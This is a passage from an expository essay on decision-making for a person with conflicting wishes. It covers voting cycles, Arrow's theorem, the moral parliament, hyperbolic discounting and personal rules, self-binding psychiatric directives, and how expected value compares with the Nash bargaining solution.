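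A vote needs only each part's ranking of the options. Voting also suits someone with many parts, because bargaining among ten parts might involve trades between 45 pairs, while ten ballots are quick to count. Some people describe themselves as having many parts. Vienneau (2009) quotes Bismarck as saying that Faust complained of two souls, but that he, Bismarck, had "a whole squabbling crowd".

### The larger wish keeps winning

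Suppose each wish has votes in proportion to its weight, 60 for the wish to stay and 40 for the wish to go. Staying beats both going and the part-year arrangement by 60 to 40. If each wish votes only for its favourite, the part-year arrangement gets no votes. It would lose even if it were worth 9.9 to both wishes. The wish to go has 40% of the weight but no influence on this decision or any later one where the two disagree.

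Other ballots don't reliably select the compromise. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each ranking, here 2, 1 and 0. Staying gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, the part-year arrangement gets 1 and going gets 0.8, so staying wins again. In approval voting, each wish votes for every option it can accept. If both accept the part-year arrangement and neither accepts its last choice, the compromise gets all 100 votes and staying gets at most 60. If the wish to stay accepts only staying, staying wins. The result depends on which options each wish can accept, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

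### Three wishes in a circle

With more than two wishes, majority voting may not produce a ranking. Suppose the woman has three wishes of equal weight, and her options are staying (S), going (G) and the part-year compromise (C).

| Wish | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| To have a settled home | S | G | C |
| To do the work | G | C | S |
| To be good company for her father | C | S | G |

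The first wish favours moving once over repeatedly packing suitcases. The third favours the part-year arrangement because she is more cheerful at home when she has been away. Two of the three wishes rank S above G, two rank G above C, and two rank C above S. Whatever she chooses, a majority of her wishes rank another option higher.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785. Unequal weights don't remove it unless one wish has at least half the total. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, for example, any two wishes still outvote the third. If each of three equally weighted wishes were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, would produce a cycle.

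A helper who settles such a case by comparing two options at a time will unknowingly decide the outcome by choosing the order of the comparisons. If the helper first compares staying with going, staying wins but then loses to the part-year arrangement. If the helper first compares going with the part-year arrangement, going wins but then loses to staying. Whichever option the helper leaves until last wins. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, rejects pairwise voting within one person for this reason. A helper can guard against this by running the comparisons in every order before reporting a result.

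Finding an option that no wish ranks last is also a quick way to rule out a cycle among three. If every wish has an ideal number of months abroad and ranks arrangements lower the further they are from that number, none will rank the part-year arrangement last. The wish for a settled home breaks this pattern because it ranks that middle arrangement last. A cycle can arise even when each criterion is simply a matter of less or more being better. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gets one by ranking four engineering designs by weight, cost and power-to-weight ratio.

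### May's marriage partners

Kenneth May, a mathematician at Carleton College, tested whether an individual's choices cycle in this way. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that they would when the person judges options by several criteria. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the experiment, in which May offered 62 college students three imaginary marriage partners, who ranked as follows:

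| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw only two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and had to pick one each time. Seventeen of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May proposed that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria, which is majority rule among criteria.

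The 27% is close to what chance would produce, since students choosing at random would cycle a quarter of the time. But all 17 cycles ran in the direction that majority rule predicts. Random cycles would run each way about half the time, so all 17 would match the prediction only about once in 130,000 times. The shared direction also weakens the objection that May had forced indifferent students to choose, since students with no preference should have cycled in both directions. The other 45 students didn't cycle, perhaps because one quality mattered more to them than the other two together.

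The sociologist Arnold Rose thought that most such cycles came from carelessness. In a 1957 study, he had 74 students compare 13 crimes two at a time for seriousness, and repeat the task two months later. Only three students avoided cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles in the first round didn't recur in the second. The rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together. Rose's result is a good reason to repeat the questions, but it doesn't undermine May's explanation, because Rose asked about only one quality, whereas May's choices involved trade-offs among three.

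Andreas Papandreou presented an experiment at the same 1952 meeting as May and found little sign of cycles. Each set of choices involved four tickets divided between two activities, such as three basketball games and one concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. These mixtures lie on a line, as months abroad do, so someone with a favourite mixture has no reason to choose in a cycle.

If the woman's answers form a cycle, the helper should therefore ask again a few weeks later. If the cycle has vanished or reversed, it was probably noise. If it returns in the same direction, that suggests she is counting reasons, and the helper can then ask whether those reasons matter equally to her.

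### Arrow's theorem for one person

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based on rankings meets a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them for voters, and they carry over to wishes:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
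- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every wish prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single wish always gets its way.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the wishes order those two.

Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to one person in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker" (1986). They treat a person who ranks options in several respects as an electorate, with each respect as a voter. Vienneau concludes that such a person can't in general have a single overall ranking, and adds that Krause calls the person's way of choosing among the rankings "character". So two people with the same wishes could choose differently because they combine those wishes differently.

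The theorem is a problem for a person only if its conditions are reasonable for her. Giving up the fourth condition would mean letting one wish determine everything. That would be an odd way to treat someone who endorses all her wishes, though it wouldn't be unfair to the other wishes, since they aren't people.

The last condition, which excludes the Borda count, has a practical justification. Suppose the employer adds two cities abroad that both wishes rank below the original posting. The wish to stay ranks them last, while the wish to go ranks them just below the original posting and above the part-year arrangement. With five options, the points run from 4 to 0. Staying now gets 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and going to the original city gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. Adding two offers that she would never accept has changed the winner from staying to going.

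The first condition is the easiest to question. The helper is working with one woman who has one set of rankings, and majority rule will order her options today if those rankings don't cycle. Susan Hurley's deeper objection is that how a person values options depends on what the options are like. If the wish to be with her father ranks arrangements by nights spent at home, that ranking can't reverse while the arrangements stay the same. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, keeps the condition at first, partly because a procedure ought to work for people with different values. That reason matters less to someone helping one person than to someone designing a general method.

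Binder also shows that even two parts can produce a cycle if each can compare only some of the options. Take four jobs, A to D. Suppose that the wish to be near her father ranks A above B and C above D, the wish for good work ranks B above C and D above A, and neither ranks any other pair. If one wish decides whenever the other doesn't rank a pair, which seems fair, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

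Binder prevents cycles by requiring a minimal consistency among the parts and ranking one option above another only if some part prefers it and none objects. This rule leaves many comparisons undecided. In the case of the post abroad, the two wishes disagree about every pair of options, so the rule ranks none of them.

### Using strengths of preference

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. This reason is weaker when the voters are parts of one person, who is used to comparing her own losses.

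The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed a similar way around the theorem for scientists choosing between theories by several criteria. As Gaertner recounts, Okasha pointed to Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Both are numbers with a fixed meaning, so the theorem doesn't rule out combining them. Jacob Stegenga replied that scientists usually have only rankings for virtues such as simplicity. The woman, too, may have only rankings for some of her wishes.

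Knowing how strong each preference is on its own wish's scale isn't enough. If the helper may stretch each row separately, she can make the gap between any two options as large or small as she likes, so only their order means anything. A rule that looks at two options at a time can then only count votes. The Nash solution avoids this by also using the fallback, but that breaks the last of Arrow's conditions. To keep that condition, the helper has to be able to compare strengths across wishes.

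Such comparisons can be rough. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich proposed grading rival theories in a common language of verdicts. The woman could grade each option for each wish as "good", "bearable" or "ruinous", provided that "ruinous" is equally bad for both wishes. If going is ruinous for one wish and staying is bearable for the other, she has learnt something that no ranking could show. But if she can make finer comparisons, the helper has little reason to hold a vote, since the scores can go straight into an expected-value calculation.

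### The parliament

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament where each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might then live selfishly, apart from donating some income to research on existential risk. Bostrom called the idea a metaphor and admitted that it was somewhat under-determined.

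Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the rule the delegates believe in "proportional chances voting". They let delegates trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options and agree on compromises before the vote. Even a large majority has a reason to negotiate, because every vote against it seems to add to its risk of losing.

In the case of the post abroad, 60 delegates represent the wish to stay and 40 the wish to go. If they don't negotiate, they expect a 60:40 lottery between staying and going, which is worth 6 to the delegates for staying and 4 to those for going. The part-year arrangement is worth 7 to each group. Both groups can therefore gain by agreeing to vote for it, and it wins unanimously, although it got no votes under simple majority.

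However, something has to hold the parts to their agreement. This table gives each outcome's value first to the wish to stay, then to the wish to go.

| | The 40 vote for part-year | The 40 vote for going |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 vote for part-year | 7 and 7 | 4.2 and 8.2 |
| The 60 vote for staying | 8.8 and 2.8 | 6 and 4 |

Each side does better by voting for its own favourite, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if both sides do this, they end up with the 6 and 4 they were trying to avoid. Newberry and Ord allow deals but don't explain what would make delegates keep them. This problem is easy to fix in an imaginary parliament, because the helper can stipulate that promises are binding.

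Even with binding promises, the two sides still have to agree on terms. They could also agree on a 43% chance of staying all year, with the part-year arrangement otherwise. The wish to go would then get about what it expects from the lottery, and the wish to stay would get nearly all the benefit of the deal. At the other extreme, they could agree on a 14% chance of going all year. The helper can use the parliament to work out what happens without a deal, but needs a bargaining rule to pick a point between these extremes.

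### Testing the procedure

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She would choose the pie under My Favourite Theory, and the clams if she picked the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes. They acknowledge that this is their judgement of how the negotiations would go, because the example contains too little information for a formal verdict.

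They also claim that the parliament reaches compromises that maximizing expected value would not select. If a compromise were worth only 4 to each of the woman's wishes, no choice of credences and scales would give it the highest expected value. But the delegates wouldn't choose it either if they judged lotteries by expected score. The 60:40 lottery is worth 6 to the wish to stay, and with any other weights the lottery would still be worth at least 5 to one side, which is more than the compromise. Newberry and Ord's preferred version therefore needs extra assumptions to reach such a compromise, for instance that delegates dislike risk.

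Protection for minorities also depends on a compromise being available. If the employer rules out the part-year arrangement, the woman stays, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' version without a draw, and the 40 delegates never had the chance they believed they had. If the three wishes form a cycle, each option gets a third of the votes, so choosing the option with the most votes doesn't select one. Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament can produce Condorcet cycles when it compares options in pairs, and they call this a major theoretical defect.

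The result also depends on which options are put to the vote. One suggestion is to choose them by common sense, but in practice the helper writes the list, and a helper who offers only "stay" and "go" has decided for staying. Letting delegates propose options is a safeguard only if the helper tries to think of proposals for each side. It's worth asking the woman to propose one arrangement on behalf of each wish.

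Newberry and Ord don't discuss threats, which can overturn the result. Suppose the delegates for going threaten to vote for the lasting quarrel with her father, which scored −15 for the wish to stay and 0 for the wish to go. If they did so while the delegates for staying voted for staying, the expected score for the wish to stay would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0. The delegates for staying would then do no worse by letting her go outright. The delegates for going would lose the 4 points they could expect from the lottery if they carried out the threat, so the other side may not believe them. But if delegates can make binding promises, they may also be able to make binding threats. The helper can exclude threats by stipulating that delegates vote for their own favourite whenever there is no deal.

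The parliament leaves so much unspecified that it is closer to a family of methods than a single one, as Newberry and Ord say. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Expected value is one in which delegates score every option honestly, without making deals, and the option with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord suggest that fully specifying the parliament might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

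Later work has made something close to their parliament computable for a single decision with known scores. Kaczmarek and colleagues' formula, like the parliament, starts from a proportional lottery, but it needs a score for every option. A helper who turned to voting because the woman could only rank her options doesn't have those scores.

The parliament needs less information. The helper can ask her whether she would take the part-year arrangement over a lottery with a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of going, first if only the wish to stay counted, and then if only the wish to go counted. If she says yes both times, the delegates both accept the compromise, and the helper doesn't need to know whether it is worth 7 or 9. If she says no to either, the helper needs to look for a different compromise before letting the 60 votes decide.

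## Deals between present and future selves

The bargain and the vote both work only if the helper can consult all the wishes at once. But the woman may have different wishes at different times. She may want to go when she is at her desk on a Monday, but want to stay on Sunday evening, when she has just come back from her father's house and taking the post seems vain, so her answer depends on when the helper asks.

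On the uncertainty model, the helper could allow for the slant of a Sunday answer, because there was a settled truth behind it. Here there may be none. Each answer can be an accurate report of what she wants at the time, and an average of the two would describe her on neither day. (A recommender system that learns from her clicks has the same weakness, since its data come only from whichever self is clicking.)

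The two selves also cannot meet to negotiate, and each can undo what the other does. If Monday's self sends an application, Sunday's self can withdraw it, only for it to be sent again on Monday. A deal between them needs something that lasts from one day to the next, such as a rule she keeps, an arrangement that is hard to undo, or another person who holds her to it.

### Why a preference reverses as a reward comes near

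The best-known account of such reversals comes from the psychiatrist George Ainslie. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the value of a future reward as

present value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which value falls by a fixed proportion for each day of delay. Someone who discounts exponentially never changes her mind just because time has passed. If she prefers the smaller, earlier reward at the last moment, she preferred it all along. The hyperbolic curve is steeper at short delays and flatter at long ones, which lets a small reward overtake a larger one as it comes near.

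Suppose the woman has accepted the part-year arrangement and promised to ring her father every tenth evening while she is abroad. The calls are long and begin with his complaints. A free evening is worth 55 to her at once, while a call is worth 100, but only the next day, when she is glad to have made it. These numbers are invented, as is the value of k, which is 1 per day. Ten days before a call, the free evening is worth 55 ÷ 11 = 5 and the call 100 ÷ 12 = 8.3, so she intends to ring. When the evening comes, the call is worth 100 ÷ 2 = 50, so she skips it for the 55. Her preference reverses about five hours before the call is due, although she has learned nothing new.

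Experiments have found reversals of this kind over spans from days to decades. Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 after one year to $100 after three often lost that preference when both payments were delayed by three more years. The main rival formula, introduced by the economist David Laibson, keeps exponential discounting but adds a jump in value when a reward is imminent. It doesn't easily explain this result, because neither payment was immediate in either choice. Even pigeons will peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

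Arló-Costa (2005), in *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, holds that other theories of choice can explain reversals at least as well. A helper doesn't have to settle that, because in practice the reversal only has to be regular enough to predict. The formula also covers only reversals that come from nearness in time. If Sunday's change of mind comes from having just seen how frail her father looks, it may be a response to a reason, which a discount curve can't explain.

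### Choosing for many evenings at once

The woman does better if she decides about several calls together. The table shows each option's value as of tonight for three calls spaced ten days apart.

| | Skip (55 that evening) | Ring (100 the next day) |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 55 | 50 |
| In ten days | 5 | 8.3 |
| In twenty days | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| All three | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Tonight's call loses on its own, but the three calls narrowly win as a bundle, and a bundle of ten would win by 75.6 to 69.8. The effect depends on the flat tail of the hyperbolic curve, which leaves distant rewards with enough value to add up. Ainslie compares an exponential and a hyperbolic curve that both give a reward of 10 a value of 1 when it is ten days away. Four such rewards, ten days apart, add up to 1.11 on the exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbolic one. With ten rewards, the exponential total is still 1.11,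 while the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. They found amounts at which each student slightly preferred a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one, then offered five such choices several days apart. Many more students waited for the larger sums when they had to make all five choices at the start than when they chose each time. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water for three trials at a time, so bundling doesn't require the ability to make resolutions.

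The students who chose all at once could not change their choices later, but the woman can. As she values things tonight, her best plan is to skip this call and make the other two, which is worth 55 + 8.3 + 4.5 = 67.9. If she believes she will follow that plan, bundling the calls gives her no reason to make tonight's. Bundling gives her a reason only if she takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later evenings.

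### A truce that one lapse can break

Ainslie calls a resolution that works in this way a personal rule, and compares it to a truce. Each of her successive selves wants the calls to continue but would like to be the one exception. He gives the example of countries that refrain from using nuclear weapons because one use might make nuclear war general. He points out that the comparison is imperfect because a later self has no motive to take revenge on an earlier one. The truce depends on her confidence that she will make the later calls. If she skips tonight, she has less reason to believe she will make them, and without them there is little point in making the next one.

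Ringing tonight leaves her 5 points worse off but raises the chance that she makes the later calls. If she makes either all of the later calls or none, making them is worth 5.3 points more than skipping them when there are two to come, or 10.8 points more when there are nine. With three calls in the bundle, ringing tonight would have to raise that chance by 95 percentage points to be worthwhile. With ten, a rise of 46 points is enough.

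Suppose she is in the second position. She thinks she is 90% likely to keep up the calls if she rings tonight and 30% likely if she doesn't. The difference is 60 points, so she rings. Then she misses a call after a bad day at work. The next time, she thinks she is only 60% likely to keep up the calls if she rings, and still 30% likely if she doesn't. The difference is now 30 points, so she skips that call too. Missing the first call does her father little harm in itself, but it lowers her confidence and so takes away her reason for making the next one.

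She can protect the rule by classing the bad day as an exception, but exceptions can multiply. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve wouldn't count, and then notices that the same might be true of her birthday, other people's birthdays, or Saturdays. Rules are easier to keep when there is a bright line, such as the one between drinking and not drinking at all. A diet has no such line, because people have to eat. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept the weight off. Bright lines can't be the whole explanation, since bodies also resist weight loss for reasons unrelated to rules.

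For the woman, "every tenth evening, unless I'm travelling" is a better rule than "regularly". She should name the exceptions in advance, because one she thinks of on the evening itself is probably an excuse.

### Is it bargaining at all?

One commentary in a 2005 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* discussion of Ainslie's theory accepted that a commitment gets part of its force from what the present act predicts, but argued that this can be true without any analogy to bargaining between people. It also argued that the will is not convincingly described as a competition among parties, whether these are interests or momentary selves. *Problems with internalization* (2005) added that the theory becomes harder to test when it takes concepts that get their meaning from behaviour and its consequences and places them inside the person.

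In his response to the commentators, *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics*, Ainslie (2005) wrote that he could fit every mechanism of self-control they had specified into his framework. ("Picoeconomics" is his name for the study of such bargaining within a person.) Ainslie and Gault (1997) had already insisted, in *Intention isn't indivisible*, that the theory does not entail interacting parts within the person. By 2012, Ainslie was describing the bargaining itself as a process of self-prediction.

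Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of the objection. In the example of the calls, no self offers anything to another, and every step in the calculation is a prediction. The word "bargaining" still describes why she needs the predictions: her successive selves want different things and have to find a rule they will all follow. But a helper can work with the prediction account alone. Making tonight's choice visibly count as a precedent is more useful than looking for concessions that tonight's self could make to next month's. For instance, a record of the calls could be kept where she will see it.

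Tonight's call might predict later ones only because it reveals whether she is the kind of person who keeps in touch, without changing anything. Arló-Costa considers how the theory handles Newcomb's problem, a similar puzzle in which an act is good evidence of a benefit that it doesn't cause. On Ainslie's account, though, the call does change something, because each call she makes maintains the confidence she needs to make the next one.

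### Two models of selves who share control

Economists have built models in which the selves exist side by side, which makes a real bargain possible. In *Multiself Bargaining* (Henkel 2021), two selves get the same enjoyment from each moment and differ only in how they value the future. If they don't agree, they fight a Tullock contest, in which each side's chance of winning grows with its effort and the winner chooses the action. The selves bargain to the Nash solution, with the expected result of this contest as the fallback.

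Suppose, for example, that each self has 10 points at stake over tonight's call, and the two are evenly matched. In the textbook version of the contest, each puts in 2.5 points of effort and wins half the time, so each can expect 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Both would do better with a coin flip, which would give each an expected 5 points without the effort, and better still with a short call worth 7 to both. The loss from fighting fits the experience of people who spend an evening arguing with themselves and end up neither calling nor resting.

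Henkel's model reproduces several known departures from standard economic choice, including impatience that diminishes with delay and choices that change when an unchosen option is added or removed. Its preference reversals are smooth, whereas Laibson's formula produces a single reversal. Because these departures depend on the same parameters, the model predicts that they occur together, which researchers could test.

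*Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) presents a mathematical model with three players but does not test it with an experiment. "Hot" and "Cold" both want some of every good, but Hot cares more about a tempting one. "Ego" cares only about how satisfied the other two are. It divides a budget, which could be money, time or attention, between them and lets each decide how to spend its share.

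In the numerical example, Hot wants 70% of the budget spent on the temptation, and Cold wants 40%. Both benefit from whatever either buys.

| Cold's share of the budget | What happens | Spending on the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Hot tops up the spending to its own ideal | 70% |
| 30% to 60% | Each spends its whole share on its favourite | Between 40% and 70% |
| Above 60% | Cold tops up the spending to its own ideal | 40% |

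Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a share in the middle range, so neither self gets its ideal. In their example, where both selves count equally, the best share to give Cold is about 46%. Each self spends more extremely than it would if it controlled the whole budget, because it can rely on the other to buy the rest. Together they still spend a moderate 54% on the temptation. The model also connects to the bargaining approach, since the Nash solution between Hot and Cold corresponds to some division of the budget.

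The helper's position is closest to Ego's. If each of the woman's wishes gets its own share of her time, as in Plant's version of bargaining, the model is a reason not to worry when each share goes entirely to one thing. It is also a reason to be wary of token shares, because when Cold's share rises from 10% to 25%, Hot buys less of what Cold now provides and the outcome stays the same.

Henkel's model works better when a woman's selves struggle over a single act, and Liu and colleagues' model works better when they have something to divide. Neither quite fits if her selves alternate, because the Sunday self isn't present on Monday to bargain or spend.

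### Keeping her to a rule, or tying her hands

The mildest thing a helper can do is help her keep a rule she has set for herself. A friend might ask after each tenth evening whether she called, and refuse to discuss new exceptions that evening. This strengthens the link between one call and the next while leaving her free to skip.

A commitment device goes further by making the other choice less attractive or impossible. Ainslie lists some that people use unprompted. They pay more for tempting food in small packets, set themselves deadlines for term papers, and put savings where they can't easily reach them. The woman might give her brother some money that he keeps if she misses a call.

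Weak commitment devices fail because their penalties don't outweigh the 5 points by which the free evening beats the call. A penalty she feels at once must exceed 5 points, but one she feels the next day counts for half and must exceed 10. Ten days ahead, she would give up at most 3.3 points to commit herself to the call. A required delay can be less of a burden than a penalty. If she had to cancel a call a day in advance, the free evening would be worth 27.5 points and the call 33.3 at the moment of decision, and she would keep the call.

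A helper who does any of this takes sides between the two selves. The self who chooses from a distance is better placed to compare the amounts, because when both rewards are far off, their delays are nearly equal in proportion and the choice is close to a plain 55 against 100. But the self on the spot may know something that the plan left out, such as how exhausted she is or how cruel her father was last time. Henkel's model favours neither self. One way to check is to ask her some days later, when neither reward is near, whether she is glad she skipped the call. If she usually is, the helper has more reason to change the rule than to change her behaviour.

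### Instructions for a time when she will object

The strongest measure is an advance instruction that others are to follow even if she protests. The main real example is the self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens. Van Melle and Scholten (2023) define it as a psychiatric advance directive in which someone can consent beforehand to compulsory care in a future crisis.

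Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what people with the illness think of these directives. In autumn 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who gave usable answers, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave in their own words, and many gave more than one.

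| Reason or concern | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts their thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as timely treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with drafting or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Damage to rights, respect or autonomy | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

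Most supporters described a definite change in themselves, after which they could no longer decide properly. Some saw binding themselves as a form of control. One, who already lets staff detain them when necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Some opponents feared that a directive would be out of date, and others said that a decision made during an episode is still their own. One person enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected no psychiatrist to agree. Another was afraid of a controlling family.

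The two camps disagree about whether a person endorses both wishes. Supporters of directives disown the wish to refuse treatment, so they see nothing to bargain about. Those who think a manic wish can be valid are describing two selves who each have a claim, and a directive lets one of them set the terms.

The 77% figure is an uncertain measure of support. Few people replied, most of them were white British and well educated, and the question began by telling them that "Some people think" such a statement is a good idea. It asked about respecting an advance care plan in general and didn't mention compulsory treatment. Such plans don't always call for treatment, either. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, 20% of the sample would like to refuse all medication. The problem that this section began with also applies here, because people who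 fill in a long questionnaire are probably well at the time, so most of the answers came from the selves who would do the binding. Experience of detention at least didn't put people off. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36% had been detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

### What the law allows

Gergel and colleagues report that some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for self-binding directives. The Netherlands has done so since 2008 and revised its rules in 2020. According to a factsheet from the Dutch care provider Fivoor (2020), patients state which forms of compulsory care staff may use, in what circumstances and for how long, and whom the clinician may contact. Fivoor recommends the directive mainly for people whose illness comes and goes and who have had care before, since they know from experience what they want.

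According to Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?*, Dutch law requires compulsory care to be the only way to remove serious harm, proportionate to that harm, and effective. A judge authorises it, or a mayor in a crisis. The page lists the self-binding declaration as one way for patients to keep some control. In *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry*, Berghmans explored a more far-reaching kind of contract, which would apply even when the patient doesn't meet the legal standard of dangerousness, and set out ten requirements for it.

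In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people make advance decisions to refuse treatment, but few people with bipolar disorder have made one. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys in which about 10% and 6% had done so. Statements that request treatment were slightly more common, at 11% and 17%.

The main legal worry is that staff might enforce a directive too early, while the person can still decide for herself. Some scholars would allow this, for example because they think her long-term values take priority. Most people in Gergel and colleagues' survey seem to have assumed that a directive takes effect only once she loses the ability to decide. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the distinction between having and lacking that ability and wants to abolish involuntary treatment altogether, though it supports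 advance planning.

The woman in the post-abroad case isn't ill, and she can decide for herself on both Sunday and Monday. Nothing in these laws would let a helper overrule her because she said something different last week. She can still leave instructions that slow her down. She might tell her brother that if she rings at midnight in her first month abroad and begs him to book a flight home, he should wait three days and then ask her again. If she still wants the flight, he should book it.

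## Where the two models recommend different actions

In the basic version of the post-abroad case, both models recommend the part-year arrangement, so a helper who can't tell whether the woman is unsure or divided may not need to know. But with small changes to the case, the models recommend different actions. The table collects the earlier results, with credences or weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The middle column uses expected value, and the last column uses the weighted Nash solution, with a fallback of zero for both parts unless the row gives a different one.

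| Version of the case | Uncertainty model | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | Part of each year | Part of each year |
| Staying counts four times as much | Stay | Part of each year |
| No part-year arrangement available | Stay | A 60:40 lottery, or about four years in ten abroad |
| Without a deal she would drift, which is worth 5 to the wish to stay | Part of each year | One third staying, two thirds part-year |
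| She can say which wish is the true one, with 80% reliability | Ask, then follow her answer | Part of each year, whichever she names |

### What drives the differences

The two rules are more alike than they look. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the option with the largest Nash product is also the one with the largest value of

w₁ × log(u₁ − d₁) + w₂ × log(u₂ − d₂).

Expected value adds up weighted points, while the Nash solution adds up weighted logarithms of the gains over the fallback. This difference explains most of the table. For example, multiplying the points from the wish to stay by four adds the same amount to every option's Nash total, so the ranking doesn't change.

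Logarithms also rise steeply at first and then flatten. With equal weights, raising a part's gain from 1 to 2 adds as much to the total as raising it from 5 to 10. Taking away a part's last few points therefore lowers the total sharply, so when no compromise is available, the bargaining solution still leaves both parts with something. Expected value counts every point equally. Each extra percentage point of probability on staying adds 0.06 and subtracts 0.04, so the best choice is to stay for certain.

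The fallback matters in the bargaining model because that model takes the logarithms of gains over it. In the uncertainty model, drifting is just another option, with an expected value of 3, and a poor option that she won't choose doesn't affect the others. The models differ in the last row because her answer is evidence about which wish is the true one. That evidence changes a credence, but it gives the helper no reason to change a weight unless the weight came from a credence.

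An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows the effect of the scale when a common unit is available. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and the chooser has time to block only one shaft fully. The chooser is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which all these lives count the same, and a version of Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

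| | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither shaft, so that some of each survive | 16 | 8 | 12 |

Expected value favours saving the canaries, because more is at stake on Singer's view. The Nash solution is to block neither shaft, which both views prefer to a coin toss between the other two options. (The example says that six giraffes and twelve canaries would survive, which would make the last row's scores 18 and 9. Expected value would then also favour blocking neither.)

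The usual pairing of model and rule isn't forced, and when Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the Nash solution to people who are uncertain, the logarithms express caution about which view is true. They illustrate this with two equally likely theories and two acts. The first act gives one theory a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, and a fair coin decides which gets which. The second always gives the first theory 2 and the second theory 1. Both acts have an expected value of 1.5. With a fallback of zero, the Nash products are 1.5 and 1.41, so the Nash solution favours the first act. (The draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

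This caution is odd because, however the coin lands, the first act gives one theory a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, just as the second act does. The Nash solution protects each theory's average score but does not account for how far the actual result may fall below it. A helper who wants to protect both of the woman's wishes should therefore consider the possible results for each wish as well as the averages.

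### Dividing the money or tossing a coin for it

The best-known case where the two rules differ is about donations. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James can give to a charity that fights poverty or to one that promotes animal welfare. He knows what each would achieve but is unsure how much animal suffering matters. Many people in his position want to give something to both.

If the value of each cause rises linearly with the money it receives, James maximizes expected value by giving everything to one of them, unless they are exactly tied. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who is torn between deworming and soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good if spent on deworming, and 40% in a theory on which it does five times as much good if spent on soup kitchens. Giving everything to deworming has an expected value of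 340, compared with 308 for a 60:40 split and 260 for giving everything to soup kitchens.

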